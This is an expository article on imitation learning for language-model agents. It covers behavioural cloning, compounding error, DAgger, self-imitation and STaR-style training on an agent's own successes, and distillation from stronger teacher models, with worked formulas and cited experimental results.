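# Imitation learning in self-evolving agents: training on the agent's own successes and on other models' demonstrations

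## From copying an expert to copying oneself

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by reproducing recorded examples of it. It suits tasks that a person can easily demonstrate but would struggle to capture in a numerical reward. For a long time it was used mainly in driving, robotics and games. Language model agents, which call tools and edit files over many steps, now learn this way too, often from recordings of their own work.

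A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. The situation $s$ is everything in the model's context (the instructions, the earlier steps and the latest tool output), and the action $a$ is the text the model produces next, including any tool call. A *trajectory* is the full record of the observations, reasoning, actions and outcome in one attempt at a task. The *demonstrator*, called the "expert" in older work, is the person, other model or agent itself that produced the behaviour to be copied.

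### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. Given $n$ demonstrated trajectories of $H$ steps each, it looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i),$$

where $a_h^i$ is the action that the demonstrator took at step $h$ of trajectory $i$. A step adds 0.01 to the loss if the clone gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at a probability of one half, and 4.6 at 0.01. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the probability of all the recorded actions taken together.

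Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction, which language models are already trained on, is the special case of behavioural cloning in which every token is an action. Behavioural cloning of a pretrained language model is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss does not account for whether the task succeeded, so a mistake in a demonstration carries the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

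### Compounding error

A clone trains on situations that the demonstrator reached but has to act in situations that the clone itself reaches. If it errs independently on 1% of steps, it finishes a 10-step task without error about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. An error can also affect later steps, because it can put the clone in a situation absent from the training data, where the 1% error rate no longer holds.

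An early case was ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University from camera images. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained it to imitate a human driver. He foresaw that the recordings would never show a driver correcting after the van had drifted, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road. To supply the missing examples, he used software that shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, in which the van appeared off centre, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

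Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short sum for the worst case, in which a clone never gets back on track. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \lesssim \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

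At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this loss is about half a step on a 10-step task and 37 steps on a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large. This quadratic growth made behavioural cloning look unsuitable for long tasks.

The evidence that language-model agents behave like this is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success rates in 23,392 agent episodes with the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ for a task of $T$ steps. Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model, solved 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model solved only 22.2%, which is consistent with an agent that persists in an error after making one. However, the average success rate across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%. Applying the formula roughly to that average gives 34%, so the models overall did better than it predicts.

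*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a wrong turn. One possible reason is that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. In a manual analysis, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks fit this pattern, though judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding of errors only as a useful null model and predicts that runs will either go well or derail badly. These works cover agents in general rather than those trained by cloning, so they provide evidence about how errors persist but little about whether cloning caused them.

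### DAgger, the classical remedy

If the trouble is that the demonstrator never visits the learner's mistakes, one can send the learner out to make them and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called this procedure Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger:

1. Record trajectories of the expert and train a first policy on them.
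2. Let the current policy act, and record every situation that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

In step 2, the expert may choose a share of the actions so that a weak early policy does not fill the dataset with useless situations. This share shrinks each round.

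Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, more laps of human driving did not reduce how often a plain clone fell off, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The plain clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from the expert's recordings. DAgger's policies reached those positions during training, and the expert's actions for them were added to the training data, so the policies learned to get free.

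The learner's expected cost is guaranteed to exceed the expert's by at most roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task, $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound becomes quadratic again. The method also requires a person or program that can supply the expert's action in any situation the learner reaches, so recorded demonstrations alone are not enough.

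### When length does not matter

For over a decade the usual lesson was that plain cloning scales badly with task length and that interactive methods such as DAgger repair it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. For cloning with the logarithmic loss given above they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

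$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the expected total reward of the expert $\pi^*$ minus that of the clone $\hat\pi$. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The task length $H$ does not appear.

Older proofs counted the clone's wrong actions in the expert's situations, then multiplied by $H$ to extend the bound to the clone's own situations. Foster and colleagues instead use the probability that clone and expert disagree *anywhere* in a run. The two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so with a deterministic expert this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and the change of situations adds no extra factor. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$.

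None of this refutes the 37% in the earlier example, which takes an error rate of 1% as given and spreads it evenly over the steps. The theorem is about what $n$ demonstrations can buy: the share of whole runs with any departure from the expert shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, for long tasks as for short ones. It holds under four conditions:

- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly.
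- The same parameters serve every step, as they do in a transformer. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$.
- The total reward has a fixed ceiling, as when a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each step can pay up to 1, then $R = H$ and the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly.
- The expert is deterministic. With a randomising expert the gap closes as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is slower. Length still drops out if the total reward is bounded, but with a reward at every step the need can again grow as $H^2$.

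The second condition reconciles this result with an earlier one by Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can query the expert. Their setting allows a different policy at every step. Foster and colleagues found that when parameters are shared across steps, querying the expert does not generally improve how the error scales with length. They did construct cases where it helps for other reasons, such as when an expert's first move is hard to copy but easy to correct afterwards.

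In their experiments on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, clones lost no more reward at 500 steps than at 50. But on a language task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to the expert, which took a more complex network to represent as the strings grew longer, so $|\Pi|$ had to grow too and the first condition no longer held.

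That condition is the most likely to fail in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues studied learners that cannot represent the expert, such as a weak student copying a powerful teacher. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, taken over whole sequences. In some cases, a policy the learner can represent has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but log-loss training produces one whose error grows as $\varepsilon^2 H$. No loss that adds up separate per-step terms avoids this growth in general.

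An agent that copies its own unfiltered runs meets the condition that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, because that policy is its own, but it learns nothing new. Keeping only the successful runs changes the policy being copied, and the network may not be able to represent the new one exactly. It can probably still match that policy more closely than it could match a much larger model's.

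### Self-evolving agents and their demonstrators

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own parameters, context, tools or architecture, using its own trajectories or feedback, to do better later. To meet their three tests, the change must come from experience and address the agent's own limits, it must last and alter the policy, and the agent must have some way to explore or start learning by itself. The second test rules out just following an instruction. Standard distillation, in which a student trains on a teacher's outputs chosen without regard to what the student has done, fails the tests. Gao and colleagues apply the tests leniently because full autonomy is still an aspiration, and they accept simple bootstrapping loops as "proto-evolution".

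Their survey sorts imitation in such agents by where the demonstrations come from:

- *Self-generated* demonstrations are the agent's own outputs, usually those that reached a correct result.
- *Cross-agent* demonstrations come from other agents, for example through a shared library of successful trajectories.
- *Hybrid* schemes mix the agent's own demonstrations with outside ones.

The survey also mentions demonstrations synthesised from interaction with an environment, but doesn't give them their own heading. It applies its categories loosely. For example, it places a recommender system that trains on its own successful recommendations under cross-agent learning.

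All of these sources give the agent a complete worked example. Gao and colleagues call such feedback prescriptive, and contrast it with the evaluative feedback of reinforcement learning, where the agent tries something, gets a score or a critique, and has to work out which of its actions earned it. For a coding agent, an exemplar is the whole path from bug report to working patch, with a target for every step, whereas from a reward the agent learns only whether the patch worked. Exemplars make learning faster and steadier but tie the agent to behaviour that somebody has already produced. Reinforcement learning can lead it to behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, but needs many more attempts and a carefully designed reward, as Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2016) stress in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics*.

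The move from copying others to copying oneself took about three decades. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on 1,200 simulated road images rather than on a human driver, and it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path. He already warned that a network trained on human driving would have to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving. By the end of the next year, the network was learning from a person at the wheel in under five minutes, as Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. DAgger then added the learner's own mistakes to the data, with an expert to correct them. In 2018, Self-Imitation Learning trained game-playing agents to repeat their own past decisions that had turned out well, and in 2022 STaR fine-tuned a language model on its own written reasoning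 when that reasoning led to the right answer. Language-model agents extend the idea to whole trajectories of tool use.

### The loop

Most of these systems run the same cycle. For example, an agent that repairs software *generates* trajectories by attempting each bug in a collection several times. A verifier, the check that decides whether an attempt counts as a success, then *selects* among them. It might run the project's unit tests and discard every attempt that fails. The developers *update* the agent by fine-tuning it on the remaining attempts, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or they leave the model unchanged and put past successes into its prompt. Then they *repeat* the cycle with the updated agent, and each pass is called a round.

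Like DAgger, the loop gathers data in situations the agent itself reaches, but it has no expert to show what the agent should have done when it went wrong. The loop discards attempts that get stuck, because they fail the tests, so the agent trains on a recovery only if it happened to recover on its own and then finished the task.

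## What training on its own successes does to an agent

An agent learns nothing new from copying its own unfiltered runs, so any improvement has to come from selecting which runs to train on. Each pass or fail from a test suite adds information about the task, and training on the passes moves that information into the policy. Each attempt provides at most one bit, with an average of about 0.7 bits if the agent passes 19% of the time and 0.08 bits if it passes 1%.

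### Self-Imitation Learning

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, built this selection into the loss of a game-playing agent. Their agent was an actor-critic, which has a policy (the actor) and a second network (the critic) that estimates the total future reward $V(s)$ from each situation. It stored its past steps in a buffer, each with the return $R$, the discounted reward that it went on to collect. It then trained on steps from the buffer with the loss

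$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\max\big(R - V_\theta(s),\, 0\big).$$

This is behavioural cloning with a weight on each step. The weight is the agent's return minus the critic's estimate, clipped at zero. If the estimate was 2 and the agent got 5, the action it took has a weight of 3. If the agent got 1, the weight is zero and the step is ignored. The critic trains on the same clipped difference, so these updates only raise its estimates. As the estimates rise, old successes whose returns no longer exceed them are ignored too.

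The justification is that the return $R$ a past run collected from a situation is a lower bound on what the best possible policy can collect from there, so any estimate below $R$ is too low. A return below the estimate doesn't show that the estimate is too high, because the best policy might collect more. The argument assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same actions always have the same result.

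Oh and colleagues alternated these updates with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key before opening a door. The plain agent often picked up the key by accident but never learned to do it reliably. With self-imitation, the agent soon learned to pick up the key again, and could then find the door by exploring randomly. It scored 2,500 points, while three agents with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations scored 273 at most. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96.1% to 138.7% of human level and helped in 35.

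Self-imitation also failed in some games. In Venture the agent never found a reward during training, so it had nothing to copy and scored zero. In James Bond and Star Gunner it learned quickly and then got stuck on a mediocre policy, which Oh and colleagues attribute to copying too much too early. The same happened in a small grid world with two apples near the start and a treasure behind a locked door. With self-imitation alone, the agent settled for the apples. It found the treasure consistently only when self-imitation was combined with an exploration bonus.

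### From games to language models

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a cruder filter to a language model's written reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next dataset. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model to avoid overfitting.

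A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to this dataset, so it eventually stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called *rationalization*. They gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They deleted the hint before training, as if the model had produced the reasoning without help.

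On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers. STaR raised its score to 68.8%, and to 72.5% with rationalization, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On grade-school mathematics, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% from training on bare answers. With GPT-2, a smaller and older model, the loop failed to start even on arithmetic.

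Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which Yuan and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, samples several solutions per problem instead of one and runs a single round. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran several rounds on Google's PaLM 2 models. They called the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, which fits a model by alternating two steps. In ReST-EM, the first step samples solutions and weights them by reward, which for a pass/fail check means discarding the failures. The second step fine-tunes the base model on the remaining solutions. Using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems, the models improved more from this method than from training on human-written solutions, and larger models gained more. The improvement tailed off after a couple of rounds.

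STaR and ReST-EM disagree about how to get training data on hard problems. Zelikman and colleagues preferred rationalization because they found that sampling more randomly produced right answers from wrong reasoning, and in the arithmetic task the model's working degenerated into nonsense. Singh and colleagues relied on random sampling and dropped rationalization because, in preliminary experiments, rationalization produced right answers from wrong reasoning. The models and tasks were different, so neither finding settles which method is better. Both groups had this problem because their filters check only the final answer, not the reasoning.

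Training an agent on its own successes again uses the behavioural cloning loss, summed over the kept trajectories. *Agent Q* (2024), a study of web-browsing agents, used this method mainly as a baseline because it tended to perform worse than reinforcement learning.

### What one round does to the policy

Take one task, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the agent chooses behaviour $y$ and $p(y)$ the chance that this behaviour passes. Among the kept runs, $y$ has a share proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p(y)$. The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in its training data, so an exact fit gives

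$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,p(y')}.$$

By Bayes' rule this is the old policy conditioned on success. The new agent behaves as the old one did on the occasions when it passed. If the agent then makes fresh attempts and trains again, each round multiplies by the pass rate once more, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,p(y)^k.$$

Suppose a coding agent has three ways of handling a task. With probability 10% it uses approach A, which always passes. With probability 15% it uses approach B, which depends on an unreliable server and passes 60% of the time. Otherwise it uses approach C, which never passes. At the start, the agent passes $0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.6 = 19\%$ of its attempts.

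| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 19% |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 86% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 90% |

The first round does most of the work because it removes C altogether. After that the filter has only the difference between 100% and 60% to work with, and B fades slowly. A short calculation gives the size of each gain. If $J_k$ is the pass rate after $k$ rounds, then

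$$J_{k+1} = J_k + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k(p)}{J_k},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k(p)$ is the variance of $p(y)$ across the behaviours the agent now chooses. An exact round can therefore never lower the pass rate on its task. It raises it only as long as the agent still mixes behaviours with different pass rates.

Now suppose that every behaviour either always passes or never does. This is normal when a model answers a mathematics question in one go, because checking the same text again gives the same result. Then $p(y)$ is 0 or 1, and $p(y)^k$ is the same for every $k \ge 1$. One exact round brings the pass rate on the task to 100%, and a second round changes nothing because the filter has nothing left to discard.

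Real systems do keep improving for a few rounds, partly because no real round is exact, since the samples are finite and training stops early. Generalisation may also contribute. Training on solved tasks can make the agent better at unsolved ones, and its first successes on those tasks then become training data. STaR's arithmetic runs show this fairly clearly. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly at adding $n$-digit numbers until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each task separately.

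Conditioning on success also leaves the odds between equally successful behaviours alone. If the agent writes nine clumsy patches for every elegant one and all of them pass, the ratio after an exact round is still nine to one. (With finite samples the rarer kind can disappear by chance, and over many rounds that costs the agent diversity.)

For a trajectory of many steps, the same use of Bayes' rule applies to each action:

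$$\pi_1(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the old agent's chance of success from situation $s$ (which includes the whole history), and $Q(s,a)$ is its chance after taking action $a$ there. If a tool call raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, the probability of making that call grows by half. So with enough data, training would also favor the better individual steps, even though the filter checks only the end of the run. However, each step is judged by how the *old* agent would have continued from it, so an excellent first move that the old agent could never follow up does not become more likely.

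### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward maximises $J(\theta)$, the probability that a run passes. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the reward of trajectory $\tau$ (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), the usual policy gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Failed runs contribute zero. Fine-tuning on successes follows the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ over the kept runs, which is

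$$\frac{1}{J(\theta_0)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

At the first step, $\theta = \theta_0$ and the two expressions are the same up to the factor $1/J(\theta_0)$. Zelikman and colleagues noted this connection when they described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient. Discarding the failures at this step therefore doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. Reinforcement learning methods that subtract a baseline, and so make failed runs less likely, have the same expected gradient with less noise.

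The difference begins with the second step. Reinforcement learning makes fresh attempts with the changed policy, whereas fine-tuning carries on with runs of the old one. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what fine-tuning is then optimising. They rewrite the pass rate as an average over the old policy's runs and apply the inequality $x \ge 1 + \log x$ to the probability ratio:

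$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\big[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Apart from the constant, the right side is the fine-tuning objective on the filtered data, so increasing that objective raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound equals the pass rate at the start, when the ratio is 1, and becomes looser as the policy changes. For a run that has become ten times as probable, the true term is 10, but the corresponding term in the bound is only $1 + \log 10 \approx 3.3$.

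Their example is a choice between two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. An agent that starts by picking at random and trains on its wins ends up choosing the better lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. More training on the same data does not help, because two thirds already matches the better lever's share of the wins. If the agent instead made new attempts and trained on those wins, the formula above gives a drop in the worse lever's share from 1/3 to 1/5 after a second round and to 1/9 after a third. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that training a language model without negative examples tends to keep the policy near the one that generated the data, which limits how much it can improve before it has to sample again.

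Qin and Springenberg propose a remedy that needs no new samples. They multiply each kept run's term by the run's probability under a recent copy of the model divided by its probability under the old policy. This gives more weight to runs that have become more probable. In the lever example, the weighting keeps reinforcing the majority choice until the agent always picks the better lever. It can also reinforce a choice that is in the majority only by chance, so they limit the weights.

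They tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with 1,000 curated reasoning traces from another model. The trained model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, and 64.1% against 60.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME difference is three problems out of 30. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which promotes a rival method, later tested the weights and found their benefit limited and sometimes negative. On the MATH500 benchmark, a small Llama model scored 5.1% with the weights and 8.7% without them. The bound is mathematically sound, but the evidence for tightening it this way is weak so far.

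None of this applies directly to training on another model's demonstrations. *GFT* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on an expert's demonstration is also a policy gradient, but one where the reward is 1 only if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly, and the gradient is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the inverse of the model's probability of doing so. If that probability is one in a million, the weight is a million. An agent's own successes need no such weight at the start of training, because they came from the policy itself.

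### Sharpening: selection without an outside check

Some systems have the model grade its own work instead of using tests. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of self-improvement as a process in which the model verifies its outputs, filters or reweights them based on that verification, and trains on the result. The model gets no outside information, so it is not obvious why it should improve.

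Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model may already hold knowledge that is hard to get out by ordinary sampling. Scoring a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the best score can be very hard. In the simplest version of their theory, the score is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer. The model generates $N$ answers to each question and is fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. They call this *sharpening*, because it concentrates the model's probability on answers it already scored highly. After fine-tuning, a single answer can be nearly as good as the best of $N$, without the computation needed to generate all $N$.

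The cost depends on how often the best answer turns up. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the answer to question $x$ that the base model finds most probable. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every question, the coefficient is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning comes close to the limit, so a cleverer loss would not do much better. A method that explores during training can escape the limit if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

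Sharpening makes a model more correct only if the answers it considers most probable are right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, comparing the most probable of 50 sampled answers with greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest word at each step. The most probable sample did better in 24 of the 42 combinations. This is modest support for sharpening, at least when answers are selected by raw probability. An agent with real unit tests is in a better position because it can select answers by whether they pass, however probable the model finds them, but it still cannot train on a success that it never samples.

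### Too few successes, or too many easy ones

Suppose an agent solves a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, a typical budget. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$, and raising it to 50% would take 69 attempts. So about twelve times out of thirteen, the task adds nothing to the training set, and the agent doesn't get better at it in the next round unless something it learned elsewhere carries over. The zero in Venture is the limiting case, in which no attempt succeeds.

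Easy tasks are overrepresented among an agent's successes. With eight attempts per task, a task the agent solves 90% of the time yields an average of 7.2 successes, and one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. If the developers pool all successes, the easy task gets 18 times the weight of the hard one, although its pass rate can rise by only 10 percentage points, compared with 95 for the hard one. In STaR's grade-school mathematics run without rationalization, the training data covered only 25% of the problems, even after 36 rounds.

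Training on the pooled successes from all tasks follows the gradient of the average pass rate. Averaging the successes within each task first, which gives each task equal weight, follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the pass rate. A rise from 5% to 10% then counts as much as one from 45% to 90%. This favours hard tasks, but only those with at least one success. With eight attempts, a task with a 5% pass rate has at least one success about a third of the time.

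The filter also discards failures that contain useful work. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to stack three cubes. If the robot stacks only two, it earns no reward, so self-imitation ignores the attempt, even though most of the behaviour is what the robot needs.

### Bad steps and lucky runs

The loss weights every step of a kept trajectory equally. If an agent deletes a configuration file by mistake, restores it and then fixes the bug, training on that run also makes the agent more likely to delete the file. Other runs can correct this, because by the formula for single steps, an action that lowers the chance of success loses probability once the data include enough runs from the same situation. But a long agent run may be the only one of its kind in the dataset, and then no other runs offset the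 mistake. Steps that are useless but harmless have $Q(s,a) = V(s)$, so even unlimited data would leave them just as common as before.

Filters can also accept runs that reach the right result through wrong reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a guess is correct about one time in five, whatever reasoning precedes it. How many of these runs a filter accepts depends on its precision, the share of accepted runs that are actually correct.

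Luck in the environment is harder to catch, because a lucky run really did succeed. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice of three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. An agent picks among the three at random, and a clone trains on the runs that earned exactly 1. A third of those runs took the gamble and two thirds the safe action, so the clone averages

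$$-2.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.17,$$

even though it could have had 1 every time. More data from the same agent do not help. In the clone's training data that gamble never loses, because the filter has removed every run in which it did.

Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on an outcome gives a policy that reliably achieves it if and only if the environment behaved the same way in the runs with that outcome as it does in all runs. They then tested agents that learn to act according to a requested return, which is much the same as cloning the runs that earned it. On a scale where 1.0 is the best possible, these agents scored 0.80 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent and 0.57 at the number puzzle 2048. A method that grouped runs by the agent's actions and judged each group by its average return scored 0.99 and 0.81.

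The original Self-Imitation Learning has this flaw too, because its lower bound assumes a deterministic environment. Pshikhachev and colleagues note that when the environment is random, the critic can come to estimate the highest return ever seen from a situation instead of the expected return. The ordinary updates between self-imitation updates partly correct this overestimate.

A language-model agent might get lucky because of a flaky test, a website that happened to load, or a simulated user who happened to be agreeable. Fresh rounds help if sound behaviour passes the filter more often than lucky behaviour. In the gambling example, the average would rise from −0.17 to 0.30 after a second round and 0.61 after a third. But if only a gamble can reach the payout that counts as success, the filter keeps only gambles, and further rounds never bring the safe action back.

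## Choosing who demonstrates and on whose runs

An agent that never solves a task has no success of its own to copy, so developers often use a teacher. The teacher can be the agent itself, a stronger model, or the agent with *privileged context*, which is information it lacks while acting, such as a solution or what happens later in the run. Developers also have to choose whether the situations to train on come from the teacher's runs or the student's.

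| Who teaches | Whose runs | Procedure | Cost | In its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own | Keep the runs that pass a check and fine-tune on them | Many failed attempts | Needs no other model |
| A stronger model | The teacher's | Fine-tune the student on the teacher's successful transcripts | Teacher runs, paid for once | Reaches tasks that the student never solves |
| A stronger model | The student's | The student acts, and the teacher gives its probabilities at every step | Fresh student runs, each with a teacher pass | Covers the student's own mistakes |
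| The agent with privileged context | The demonstrator's | The agent reads a solution and gives its probabilities along it, or rewrites it | One extra pass, or one rewrite | Stays close to the agent's own way of writing |
| The agent with privileged context | The student's | The agent acts, then rescores its run with the extra information | Fresh runs, each with a second pass | Needs no stronger model and can use failed runs |

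An agent that teaches itself without extra information can train only on its own runs, with a filter to choose which ones to keep. Every other combination of demonstrator and runs uses something the student doesn't have when it acts.

### Transcripts from a stronger model

The oldest form of distillation is behavioural cloning with a better model as the demonstrator. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied it to long coding tasks. They turned each of 100,000 changes that developers had made to public software projects into a task. The agent gets the project from before the change and has to write the new feature, and it succeeds if its code passes the unit tests.

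The teacher was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It worked on 50,000 of these tasks and on 3,000 longer ones, each made by joining five tasks. It used three *harnesses* (the programs that give a model its tools and run its loop) so that the student would not come to depend on one. Only runs that passed every test went into the training set, which left 40,820 trajectories, about one for every four combinations of task and harness. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning it on these trajectories, the developers trained it with reinforcement learning on 8,000 further tasks.

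| Benchmark | Student before training | After copying | After reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 10.2 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 79.8 |
| NL2Repo | 17.9 | 23.8 | 34.7 | 48.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | 0 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43.8 | 58.4 | 77.5 | 86.2 |

Training on the teacher's transcripts closed between 8% and 38% of the score gap between student and teacher. It did best on Terminal Bench and SWE-Bench Verified and worst on SWE-Marathon, where the untrained student scored zero and would have had no successes of its own to learn from. Reinforcement learning then added more than the transcripts had on four of the five benchmarks. No student was trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the final score depended on the transcripts. The results on FrontierSWE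 and SWE-Marathon are also less certain because those benchmarks have only 17 and 20 tasks.

A stronger teacher can be worse for a small student if its transcripts pull the student far from its own way of writing. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size. The further a dataset moved the model's output distribution, the more the model's scores fell on five benchmarks outside mathematics, with a rank correlation of −0.85. When they kept the problems fixed and varied the solutions, the model learned the most mathematics and kept the most coding ability by training on its own correct solutions. It did worst when trained on the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

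One remedy is to have a slightly larger model from the student's own family rewrite each demonstration, and to keep the rewrite if its final answer is still right. Students with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters averaged 56.4 on new tasks after fine-tuning on the rewrites, compared with 52.2 after fine-tuning on the original demonstrations.

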